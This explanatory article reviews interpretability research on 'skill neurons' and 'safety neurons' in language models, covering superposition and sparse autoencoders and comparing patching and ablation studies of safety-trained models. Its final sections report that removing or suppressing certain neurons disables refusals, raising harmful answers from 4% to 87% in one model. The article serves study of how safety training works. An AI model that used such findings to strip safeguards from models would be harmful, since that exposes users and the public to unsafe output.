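# Xiaozhi Wang's skill neurons and safety neurons, and the dispute over single neurons as a unit of interpretation

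## What Wang claims, and why single neurons are disputed

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by how its internal parts work. Researchers disagree about which parts of a language model to study. Some look for neurons, the network's smallest computing elements, that account for a stored fact, the ability to do a task, or a behavior such as refusing dangerous requests. Others hold that most neurons each respond to several unrelated concepts, and that explanations need different units, which a second network has to extract.

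Xiaozhi Wang co-led two studies of neurons. He received his doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua University in June 2025 and became an assistant professor at its Shenzhen graduate school that August. His Tsinghua profile lists his main interests as understanding the inner workings of large models and using that understanding to improve their architecture, training and evaluation.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, reported "skill neurons", whose activations predict the right answer on tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a preprint that later appeared at the NeurIPS conference, studies "safety neurons", whose activations differ most before and after a model's safety training. Wang seems not to have replied directly to the case against interpreting single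 neurons, so readers have to infer his position from his papers and research pages.

### What counts as a neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector x of d numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the feed-forward block computes

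FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

K and V are matrices of learned weights with one row per neuron, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and f is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neuron i takes the dot product of x with row i of K, adds a constant and applies f to get its activation. The block multiplies each row of V by the activation of its neuron and adds up the results. So a neuron's row of K determines what it responds to, and its row of V determines what it adds to the token's vector.

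Llama2-7b, one of the models in the safety study, has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in all. Models in this family also multiply each activation by a second learned function of x, but a neuron is still one coordinate of the hidden layer, with its own row of V.

Without f, one could rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, undo the rotation in V and get the same output, so no set of axes would deserve more attention than another. But f acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation before it generally changes the output. The axes on which f acts (the neurons) are therefore a real part of how the model computes.

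Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), from Anthropic and Harvard, call such axes a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their paper is a standard reference for the case against neurons, but they agree with Wang on the definition, reserving the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis. They add that the nonlinearity encourages a network to line up meanings with neurons but does not guarantee it.

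### Prediction, causation and meaning

The phrase "skill neuron" can carry three different claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The weakest claim is that the neuron's activation predicts the model's behaviour or the right answer to a task. This correlation can hold even if the rest of the model doesn't use the neuron. The causal claim is that changing the neuron changes the behaviour, which an experimenter can test by adding noise to the activation or overwriting it. The claim about meaning is that the neuron stands for one thing and is therefore the right unit of analysis. A neuron could pass the predictive and causal tests without standing for one thing. For example, a neuron that responds to both sarcasm and tax law would predict sarcasm in film reviews, and damaging it would make the model worse at detecting sarcasm, but calling it a "sarcasm neuron" would leave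 out its response to tax law.

Wang's papers assert the predictive and causal claims outright, but they vary in how far they assign meanings to neurons. Wang and colleagues write that skill neurons "encode task-specific skills", and they ran checks to rule out that the neurons merely track keywords. This comes close to assigning each neuron a meaning. But their tests of specificity only compare seven classification tasks with one another, so a neuron could pass them all while responding to something quite different in ordinary text. They also don't compare neurons with any other unit. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* is more modest, and lists among its limitations that it identifies which neurons affect safety but not how. It also finds that safety and helpfulness depend on largely the same neurons, which counts against reading a safety neuron as being about safety alone.

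The two studies also differ in scale. The skill-neuron method scores neurons one at a time, and for several tasks the best single neuron predicts the label about as well as the whole tuned model. The safety neurons are a set of about 20,000, close to 6% of the neurons in Llama2-7b; the abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* gives the share as about 5%. Calling this a "single-neuron" account of safety would be misleading. Even in the skill-neuron work, the term fits the prediction results better than the causal ones, because the noise experiments disturb many neurons together.

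### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of cats and of cars. Researchers tested whether it was detecting something the two share, and found that only cats and cars activated it. A neuron that detected sleekness, for example, would also respond to images of snakes and ferrets.

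Such tests depend on the observer thinking of the right shared property. A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. An observer without the concept of entropy would call it polysemantic.

The post distinguishes polysemanticity, which people observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Elhage and colleagues treat a network as representing features, or properties of the input, by directions in its activation space. Superposition occurs when there are more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. This makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without superposition. For example, two features can lie in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the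 axes of two neurons. The features then don't overlap, but each neuron responds to both.

For example, suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap between any two directions, measured by their dot product, is −0.5. Perpendicular directions would have an overlap of 0, but a plane can hold only two mutually perpendicular directions. When several features are present, their directions add. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the two activations with its direction and applying a ReLU.

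| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-out for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 goes up for A and down for B and C. Neuron 2 goes up for B, down for C and does not react to A. Neither neuron has a single meaning. Errors appear only when features occur together; the read-out is perfect when one occurs alone, because the overlap of −0.5 produces a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero.

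That is why the arrangement produces little error when features are rare. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and occurs independently with probability p. The expected squared error of the triangle is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and always guess the average value of C, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). If each feature is present half the time, the triangle is worse (0.56 against 0.25). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller. Many features of language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that a language model may contain information about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens.

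They also showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three features of equal importance and sparsity, the best layout is the equilateral triangle above. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for many more features.

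The triangle is an imperfect model of Wang's neurons because its hidden layer is linear, whereas a ReLU neuron's output can never be negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore ran a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When features were present more than half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were present between about a fifth and a half of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, while the next three shared two neurons in a kind of binary code. When they were present 8% of the time or less, all five neurons were polysemantic.

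*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models with 1,000 features, more frequent features tend to be better represented, and most features are either almost fully represented or almost absent.

So under this theory we should expect many mixed neurons and some clean ones, mostly for common or important features. Sentiment is common in text, so a sentiment neuron of the kind Wang reports might well be clean, but it might only look clean. In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues saw many neurons with one main feature and several weaker ones, and anyone who inspected only the strongest activations of such a neuron would miss the mixture. They said it was very unclear how far any of this carries over to full-size language models, though they thought neurons with one clean meaning were rare there.

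### Sparse autoencoders as the alternative

If features are overlapping directions, one remedy is to find the directions after training. Elhage and colleagues proposed this as a problem of sparse coding, and the tool that researchers have since used most for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. Call one vector of activations h. The encoder computes

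z = ReLU(Eh + c)

where z has many more entries than h. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from z:

ĥ = Dz + g

Training adjusts E, D, c and g to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, |h − ĥ|² + λΣzⱼ. The columns of D are usually held at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. Either way, the SAE reconstructs each h from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit's direction is its column of D, and researchers interpret the unit by looking at the text that activates it.

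Without the sparsity requirement, a sufficiently large SAE could copy the neurons and rebuild h perfectly while revealing nothing. In the triangle example, an SAE with three units can place one on each corner. It then needs only one active unit to describe any input that contains a single feature, whereas describing B or C with the original neurons takes two non-zero numbers.

Critics of neurons prefer these units mainly because they want a complete list of what a model represents. To argue that a model has no mechanism for deceiving people, one would need to check everything on that list, and a list of polysemantic neurons does not allow that. Elhage and colleagues add that the weights between two units are usually understandable only if the units themselves are.

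The method has drawbacks, several of which they foresaw. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and a larger SAE tends to split the same activity into finer features, so the features found depend partly on the researcher's settings. They are also a step removed from the model, which computes with its neurons and contains no SAE. Wang does not appear to regard the two approaches as rivals, since he has helped release software for training SAEs.

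However, his neuron papers do not address the argument. The skill neurons paper does not cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, but this means little because the two came out within months of each other. The 2024 preprint of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* cites it once, in a list of earlier work on interpretable neurons, and does not discuss it. The omission may not weaken the causal claim much. If a model stored safety-related features as directions spread across thousands of neurons, overwriting the 20,000 neurons that changed most in safety training would transfer most of those directions, and the model's behaviour would change just as it would if each neuron had its own safety function.

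## Evidence from prediction: knowledge neurons and skill neurons

### Knowledge neurons

Before Wang studied skills, other researchers had looked for the neurons behind single facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and looked for the neurons that raise the probability of "Dublin".

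To score a neuron, they set its activation to zero and raised it in 20 steps to w, its value when the model runs normally. At each step they computed the gradient, which is how fast the probability P of the right answer changes as the activation changes. The score adds up these gradients:

Attr = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Because only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were switched off. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.08. The gradient at w alone could miss this effect, for example if the probability levels off before the activation reaches w.

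A neuron can also score highly because it helps with the grammar of one sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore worded each fact in about nine ways on average. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those that recurred across most wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the required share of wordings until the average fell between two and five.

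Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the neurons with the highest activations, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.5% and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%. So a very active neuron doesn't necessarily have much influence on the answer.

The 29% drop is somewhat expected, because the neurons were selected by a score that measures the effect of switching a neuron off. Text that wasn't used in the selection gives more independent evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both halves of a fact (Ireland and Dublin, say) and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first half. But some neurons were linked to more than one fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while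 facts about different relations shared 0.09.

### How Wang and colleagues find skill neurons

Dai and colleagues selected neurons by their influence on an answer, whereas Wang and colleagues selected them by how well they predict an answer and tested their influence afterwards. Wang and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a model related to BERT with the same number of neurons, about 37,000.

Wang and colleagues began with prompt tuning, which puts vectors called soft prompts in front of the input. Training adjusts these vectors, while the model's own weights stay fixed, until the model does the task well, here by filling a blank with a word such as "Positive" or "Negative". The 127 soft prompts behave like made-up tokens. They pass through every layer, and attention lets them collect information from the real words. Wang and colleagues read each neuron's activation at these prompt tokens. When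 they used activations on the ordinary words instead, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

For a task with two labels, the scoring has four steps:

1. Average the neuron's activation at one prompt token over the training examples. This is its baseline activation.
2. On the validation examples, count an activation above the baseline as a guess of "positive" and anything else as a guess of "negative". Acc is the share of correct guesses.
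3. Compute the neuron's predictivity, Pred = max(Acc, 1 − Acc).
4. Keep the best result among the 127 prompt tokens, repeat everything with five separately trained prompts, and average the five results.

Here is how two invented neurons would do on six film reviews at one prompt token:

| Review | Neuron A (baseline 0.5) | A's guess | Neuron B (baseline 0.3) | B's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | positive | 0.1 | negative |
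| Positive | 0.7 | positive | 0.0 | negative |
| Positive | 0.4 | negative | 0.2 | negative |
| Negative | 0.2 | negative | 0.6 | positive |
| Negative | 0.6 | positive | 0.2 | negative |
| Negative | 0.1 | negative | 0.5 | positive |

Neuron A is right four times out of six, so its predictivity is 0.67. Neuron B is right only once, but reversing its predictions gives five right answers out of six and a predictivity of 0.83, so it is the more useful of the two. A low activation in neuron B predicts a positive review. If neuron B's best scores with the other four prompts were 0.81, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.82, its final score would be 0.82.

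Tasks with three labels need more than one neuron. In MNLI, for example, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Wang and colleagues split this task into two yes-or-no questions, found the best neuron for each, and trained a small classifier on the two activations.

### Results on seven tasks

The table gives accuracy in percent. The "random prompt" column shows the results of the same search with untrained prompts, and the "random model" column shows the results when the model's weights are also random.

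| Task | Full model, tuned prompt | Top neuron, tuned prompt | Top neuron, random prompt | Top neuron, random model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 50.0 |
| Tweet (sentiment)* | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 33.3 |
| MNLI (inference)* | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| QNLI (inference) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 50.0 |
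| AG News (topic) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 50.0 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 | 50.0 |

*Three labels; the score combines two neurons.

On all five tasks with two labels, one neuron comes within half a point of the whole tuned model or slightly beats it. The two topic tasks are easy, since Wang and colleagues reduced them to telling business from sports and companies from athletes. Tweet is the clear exception, where the neurons fall 14 points short, and with random prompts the trained model does no better than the random model. The random model's score was the same in all five trials, which suggests that the classifier gave the most common label every time.

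Luck can explain very little of the best neuron's accuracy on SST-2, even though that neuron was chosen from 37,000 and scored on the same validation examples used to choose it. There are about 4.7 million combinations of a neuron and a prompt token. If all their predictions on the 13,470 validation reviews were random, the best combination would reach only about 52% in a given trial. The same search on the random model reached 52.8%.

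The random-prompt column helps show how much of the ability comes from pretraining. On SST-2, a neuron is right 78% of the time with pretraining alone, and training the prompt adds more than 13 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely arise in pretraining. The results on most tasks fit this conclusion, but training the prompt also changes what reaches the neuron, and may send it information computed elsewhere in the model.

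### Whether the model uses these neurons

If the first eight layers have classified a review as positive, a neuron in layer ten that receives this result will predict the label very well, even if no later part of the model uses its output.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, demonstrated this gap between encoded and used information. They ranked the 768 coordinates of a multilingual model's word vectors by how well they revealed grammatical properties such as tense and gender. The ranking that was best for prediction with small sets of coordinates did worse when they changed the top coordinates and observed the model's output. They also found that a good classifier can hide a bad ranking, since a classifier using a random or reversed ranking sometimes outperformed another classifier using its own best ranking.

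This second problem hardly affects Wang's scores for two-label tasks, which use a single threshold instead of a trained classifier. The first problem does affect them, and Wang and colleagues addressed it by adding random noise to activations. Accuracy fell much further when they disturbed the top-ranked neurons than when they disturbed the same number of randomly chosen ones. The same neurons also mattered when they adapted the model by two other methods, one that trains only its bias terms and one that adds small new layers. So as a group, these neurons affect how well the model does the task. But disturbing neurons that merely pass on a result from earlier layers would also lower accuracy, so the noise experiments cannot show where the model does the computation.

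The size of the effect also depends on the kind of intervention. When Antverg and Belinkov set 50 coordinates for Spanish gender to zero, the model's error rate was 1%, but when they shifted the same coordinates towards the values typical of the other gender, it was 49%. Most of the errors in the second case were the right word in the wrong gender. A weak effect from one intervention is therefore poor evidence that a unit is unimportant.

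Wang and colleagues compared tasks to test whether skill neurons were task-specific. Neurons that ranked high for one sentiment task tended to rank high for the others. Disturbing the top neurons for the sentiment tasks SST-2 or IMDB also hurt accuracy on a third, Tweet, more than disturbing the top neurons for inference or topic tasks. The rankings barely depended on the answer words. When random words replaced "Positive" and "Negative", the average correlation between rankings was 0.87.

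They also tried pruning. In the top nine layers they left only the top 2% of skill neurons active, about 550 in all, and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. The loss is small for such a drastic cut, but the attention modules and the bottom three layers were intact, and they tuned prompts for the pruned model. They do not report results for keeping a random 2%, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining accuracy is due to the skill neurons.

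### What else a predictive neuron responds to

To check for keywords, Wang and colleagues listed the words most and least associated with the top SST-2 neuron. They concluded that these words "do not convey sentiments", but the lists are less clear than that. The least associated words include "bogus", "uneven", "unnatural", "illegal" and "abusers", which is roughly what one would expect from a neuron whose activation stays low for negative words.

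In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They define a neuron as Wang does. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only k neurons. With k = 1, a probe finds the single neuron that best indicates a feature.

In early layers, they found neurons that picked out compound words such as "social security" almost perfectly in the test data. In a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. But the sum of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the other phrases they responded to did not overlap. This is superposition in a real language model, and a method that scores one neuron at a time would have reported three neurons that each respond only to "social security".

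In middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to one thing. One responded to French text, and another to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased its prediction error on French by 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing one neuron increased the error by only 0.2%. The researchers think it is extremely difficult to prove that even these neurons have only one meaning, because a very rare second meaning would not show up in a random sample.

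They describe a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings. A high score can mislead in this way when titles are much more common in the test set than in real text. Suppose a neuron responds to every title token and to one in a thousand other tokens. On a test with equal numbers of each, it looks almost perfect. But if only one token in 2,000 belongs to a title, about two thirds of its activations in real text will be for something else.

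Wang's tests are more exposed to this problem because they measure predictivity only on the task's own examples. The problem may be less severe for highly predictive skill neurons, though, since they tend to be in the upper layers, and Gurnee and colleagues saw signs of much heavier superposition in the first quarter of layers than in the rest.

### Tests in other models

Wang and colleagues list as their main limits that they studied only one model, English text and classification tasks. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the study on RoBERTa-base and also found skill neurons in the encoder of T5. They then tested both models on examples altered to fool language models. RoBERTa's accuracy on QNLI dropped from 90% to 45%, and its usual skill neurons were no longer among the most predictive. T5's accuracy dropped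 from 92% to 60%, and its skill neurons stayed near the top. This comparison of two models is only suggestive, but it means a neuron's predictivity can depend on the kind of text.

The method also works in larger models. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) applied Wang's activation scores to Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, Llama2-7b answered correctly 52% of the time, while a probe of its neurons was correct 83% of the time.

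However, their results weaken the idea that a few neurons hold the skill. They ranked all the neurons of Llama2-7b by a related score, based on how each neuron's activation affects the probabilities of the possible answers, and split the ranking into 5,504 groups of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest groups did better than guessing. Information about the task is therefore spread widely, and finding one neuron that carries it does not show that the model depends on that neuron.

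Wang co-led a follow-up study of Qwen 1.5, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the threshold with a correlation between a neuron's activation and any number the researcher chooses, so the method can work without labels. For multiple-choice arithmetic, they used the model's error on each question. The neuron they found had its lowest activation on multiplications where the last digit is enough to pick the answer. For instance, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0, and only one of the choices did. The researchers had not known of this shortcut beforehand, so the method can suggest new hypotheses about a model. But they acknowledge that the evidence is purely correlational and leave causal tests to future work. The correlations also vary a lot. The tenth-best neuron had a correlation of 0.93 for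 arithmetic but only 0.43 on a test of reasoning shortcuts in language, which would account for less than a fifth of the variance.

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) offers more support for specialised neurons. It reports that task neurons mainly affect their own task, but these were the neurons left after removing those that several tasks share, so some specificity was likely from the start.

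In the most recent comparison of prediction with causation, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five Qwen and Gemma models copy a domain name or IP address from their input. They ranked units by how well each one predicted that the model was copying, and then by how much switching each one off hurt the answer. The two rankings had the same top unit in only one of the five models.

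In that model, the best unit detected the task perfectly on the original data, with an AUC of 1.0 (guessing would give 0.5). On records from another source, its AUC fell to 0.54. In three of the other models, the best single unit did worse than guessing on the new records. Detectors that used whole attention heads stayed above 0.97 in all five models.

These units are coordinates of an attention head's output, and those of Antverg and Belinkov are coordinates of a word vector. Neither kind is part of a privileged basis, so there is less reason to expect clean meanings from them than from Wang's neurons. Both studies are better evidence about the method than about feed-forward neurons. They show that a unit that predicts well on one dataset may not be causally important and may not predict well on another dataset.

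### Neurons that work in groups

Wang is also fifth of ten authors on a paper that studies groups of neurons rather than single neurons. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) scored neurons in T5 and a related model on 576 small tests of word meaning, factual knowledge and task ability. They then divided each layer into groups, either by using the model's built-in groups or by putting related neurons together.

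Specialised neurons tended to cluster in the same groups. In T5, 12% of the groups held significantly more task neurons than expected by chance, compared with 0.7% of randomly formed groups. But some neurons scored highly on tests of several functions, including both factual and task tests.

Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the last four layers of T5. Disturbing 10% of the neuron groups, chosen for their task scores, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about chance. Above 6%, disturbing groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually top-ranked neurons. If neurons worked independently, disturbing the top-ranked ones should have done the most damage. They conclude that neurons in a group cooperate, and that a single neuron cannot perform a function well without the others, however high its predictivity.

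## Evidence from intervention: patching safety neurons and editing facts

Adding noise to a group of neurons can show that a model needs them, but it reveals little about what they contribute. A stricter test is to copy the neurons' activations from a model that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't, and see whether the second model then shows it too. Wang's safety study uses this test. The 2024 preprint by Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, and the 2025 NeurIPS version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, report somewhat different numbers.

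### How the study finds and tests safety neurons

The preprint studies Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b, which have roughly 7 billion parameters each. Chen and colleagues first trained each model on ordinary conversations so that it would follow instructions. They then trained it for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred one, in this case the less harmful one. They compared each model before and after the safety training.

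The instruction-tuned model wrote answers to 200 prompts. Both models then processed the same text, and the researchers recorded every neuron's activation at each generated token. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the differences:

S = √[(1/N) Σ (a′ₜ − aₜ)²]

Here aₜ is the activation at token t before safety training, a′ₜ is the activation after it, and N is the number of tokens, about 40,000. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0.2, 0.0, 0.5 and 0.1 before training, and 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 after, its change score is 0.21. Because the differences are squared, increases and decreases cannot cancel out.

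Chen and colleagues called the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons safety neurons. They make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Most of them changed only modestly. In Llama2, 876 neurons scored above 0.1, and the cutoff for the top 20,000 was around 0.035.

Ordinary activation patching changes the prediction of one token, which is enough for "The capital of Ireland is __" but not for a harmful answer that runs to a hundred tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the patching at every token:

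1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the instruction-tuned model on the same text, overwriting those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the text, and return to step 1.

### How much safety the neurons restore

A separate model gave each answer a cost score. Lower scores mean safer answers, and the researchers treated answers that scored above zero as harmful. A list of pranks to play on a senile person, for example, scored 23.4.

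On the Beavertails test set, patching lowered Llama2's average score from −2.4 to −12.0, a drop of 9.6. Safety training itself lowered it to −11.8, a drop of 9.4, so patching recovered 102% of the effect. On HarmBench, patching lowered the score from 5.0 to −8.0, and training lowered it to −11.0. That is 13 points out of 16, or 81%. The same calculation on the preprint's other scores gives:

| Test set | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b | Gemma-7b |
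|---|---|---|---|
| Beavertails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

The average is 84%, and only three of the twelve figures exceed 90%. The preprint's abstract nevertheless reports 90% recovery, and the abstract of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports over 90% "across various red-teaming benchmarks". On Beavertails, dividing one score by the other gives more than 90% for all three models (for Gemma, −12.6 is 93% of −13.6), but this credits the neurons with safety that the models already had. A third-party summary of the NeurIPS version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* lists 101% for Llama2 on Beavertails and 76% on HarmBench, close to the preprint's results.

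Recovering 84% of the effect with 3% to 6% of the neurons is still impressive. General language ability hardly suffered. Llama2's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, stayed at 5.4. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

They also patched randomly chosen neurons, taking the same number from each layer, and saw no effect on safety. This control is weaker than it looks because most neurons have nearly the same activations before and after safety training, so patching a random set changes little. A stronger control would use neurons whose activations changed just as much for reasons unrelated to safety.

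The training method also favours an explanation in terms of neurons. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a multiplier for each activation. They applied it only to the feed-forward blocks, not to attention, so any gain in safety had to start with a change in the neurons. The study's main finding is that such a small share of neurons was enough, which the design did not guarantee.

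Even so, as in the noise experiments on skill neurons, the change need not originate in the neurons that transmit it. In the safety-trained model, the activation of a neuron in layer 25 is affected by all the rescaling in earlier layers, including the rescaling of neurons outside the chosen 20,000.

(IA)³ adjusted only 0.005% as many numbers as full training would, yet Llama2 reached −11.8 on Beavertails, not far from the −14.0 of Llama2-7b-chat, Meta's safety-trained version. Copying the activations into the original Llama2, which had received neither kind of training, also lowered its score, from 2.2 to −7.2. Much of what a model needs to answer safely therefore seems to exist before safety training. But Chen and colleagues don't know whether full training would act on the same neurons.

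They also don't know what the neurons do. They looked at which words each top neuron's row of V makes more likely, and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. Together, however, the neurons carry information about harm. A classifier using the activations of 1,500 of them at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the answer would be harmful with 79.4% accuracy on test sets it had not trained on.

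### The same neurons for safety and helpfulness

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, which researchers call the alignment tax. To look for its source, Chen and colleagues repeated their procedure with helpfulness training. The safety and helpfulness sets shared about 15,000 neurons, whereas two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama2 would share about 1,100.

They then patched only the shared neurons. Copying activations from the helpful Llama2 into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 but also its cost score by 9.7, making it less safe. Copying in the other direction lowered the cost score by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same trade-off. Training on reasoning or information extraction changed a noticeably different set of neurons, so the overlap doesn't just consist of neurons that any further training would change.

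This is good evidence that the shared neurons affect both behaviours. It also suggests that the pattern of activity across the neurons matters more than which neurons are on the list. That would fit the view of features as directions, though the study did not look for directions.

### Why other searches find different neurons

Three other teams have looked for the neurons behind safe behaviour, with quite different results. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) studies why DPO makes models produce less offensive language. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) switches off parts of safety-trained models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines ten models that accept both text and images.

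| Study | Rule for choosing neurons | Size of the set | Effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Activation changes most in safety training | 20,000 (2.9% to 5.7%) | Copying activations recovers 84% of the safety gain on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Row of V points most nearly in the direction of toxic language | 256 | Copying activations recovers 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity |
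| Zhao and colleagues | Removal alters a layer's output on every harmful request | About 0.5% | Removal raises harmful answers from 4% to 87% in Llama2-7b-chat |
| Li and colleagues | Effect on refusal stands out from that of 300 control neurons | 88 on average | Suppression lowers refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points |

Yang and colleagues found their toxic direction by training a linear classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the 256 neurons closest to this direction lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, about 3% of DPO's reduction to 0.241. The result counts against an earlier theory that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons. It doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who chose neurons by how much they changed. Their method can find a neuron that promotes closing brackets, which a search for toxic meanings would miss.

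But the rest of the study by Yang and colleagues does make safety look less concentrated. About half of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO. Patching these neurons recovered 85% of DPO's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 94% in Gemma-2-2B and more than 100% in the other two models. A recovery above 100% is not surprising, since the patch left out the neurons whose contribution to the toxic direction rose.

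In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used no activations from the DPO model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those that pushed towards toxicity and raising those that pushed against it. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, though language quality suffered more on one of two measures. Many tiny changes along one direction can therefore reduce toxicity as much as safety training does. They did not test the most-changed 5% of neurons, so it is unclear whether a set like Wang's would suffice in their models.

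Zhao and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about where safety neurons are. In Llama2-7b-chat, Zhao and colleagues found 77% of them in the attention modules, and removing those in the first ten layers almost completely disabled refusals. Chen and colleagues found most of Llama2's safety neurons in the later layers. The results differ partly because Zhao and colleagues count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, while Chen and colleagues neither trained nor searched the attention modules.

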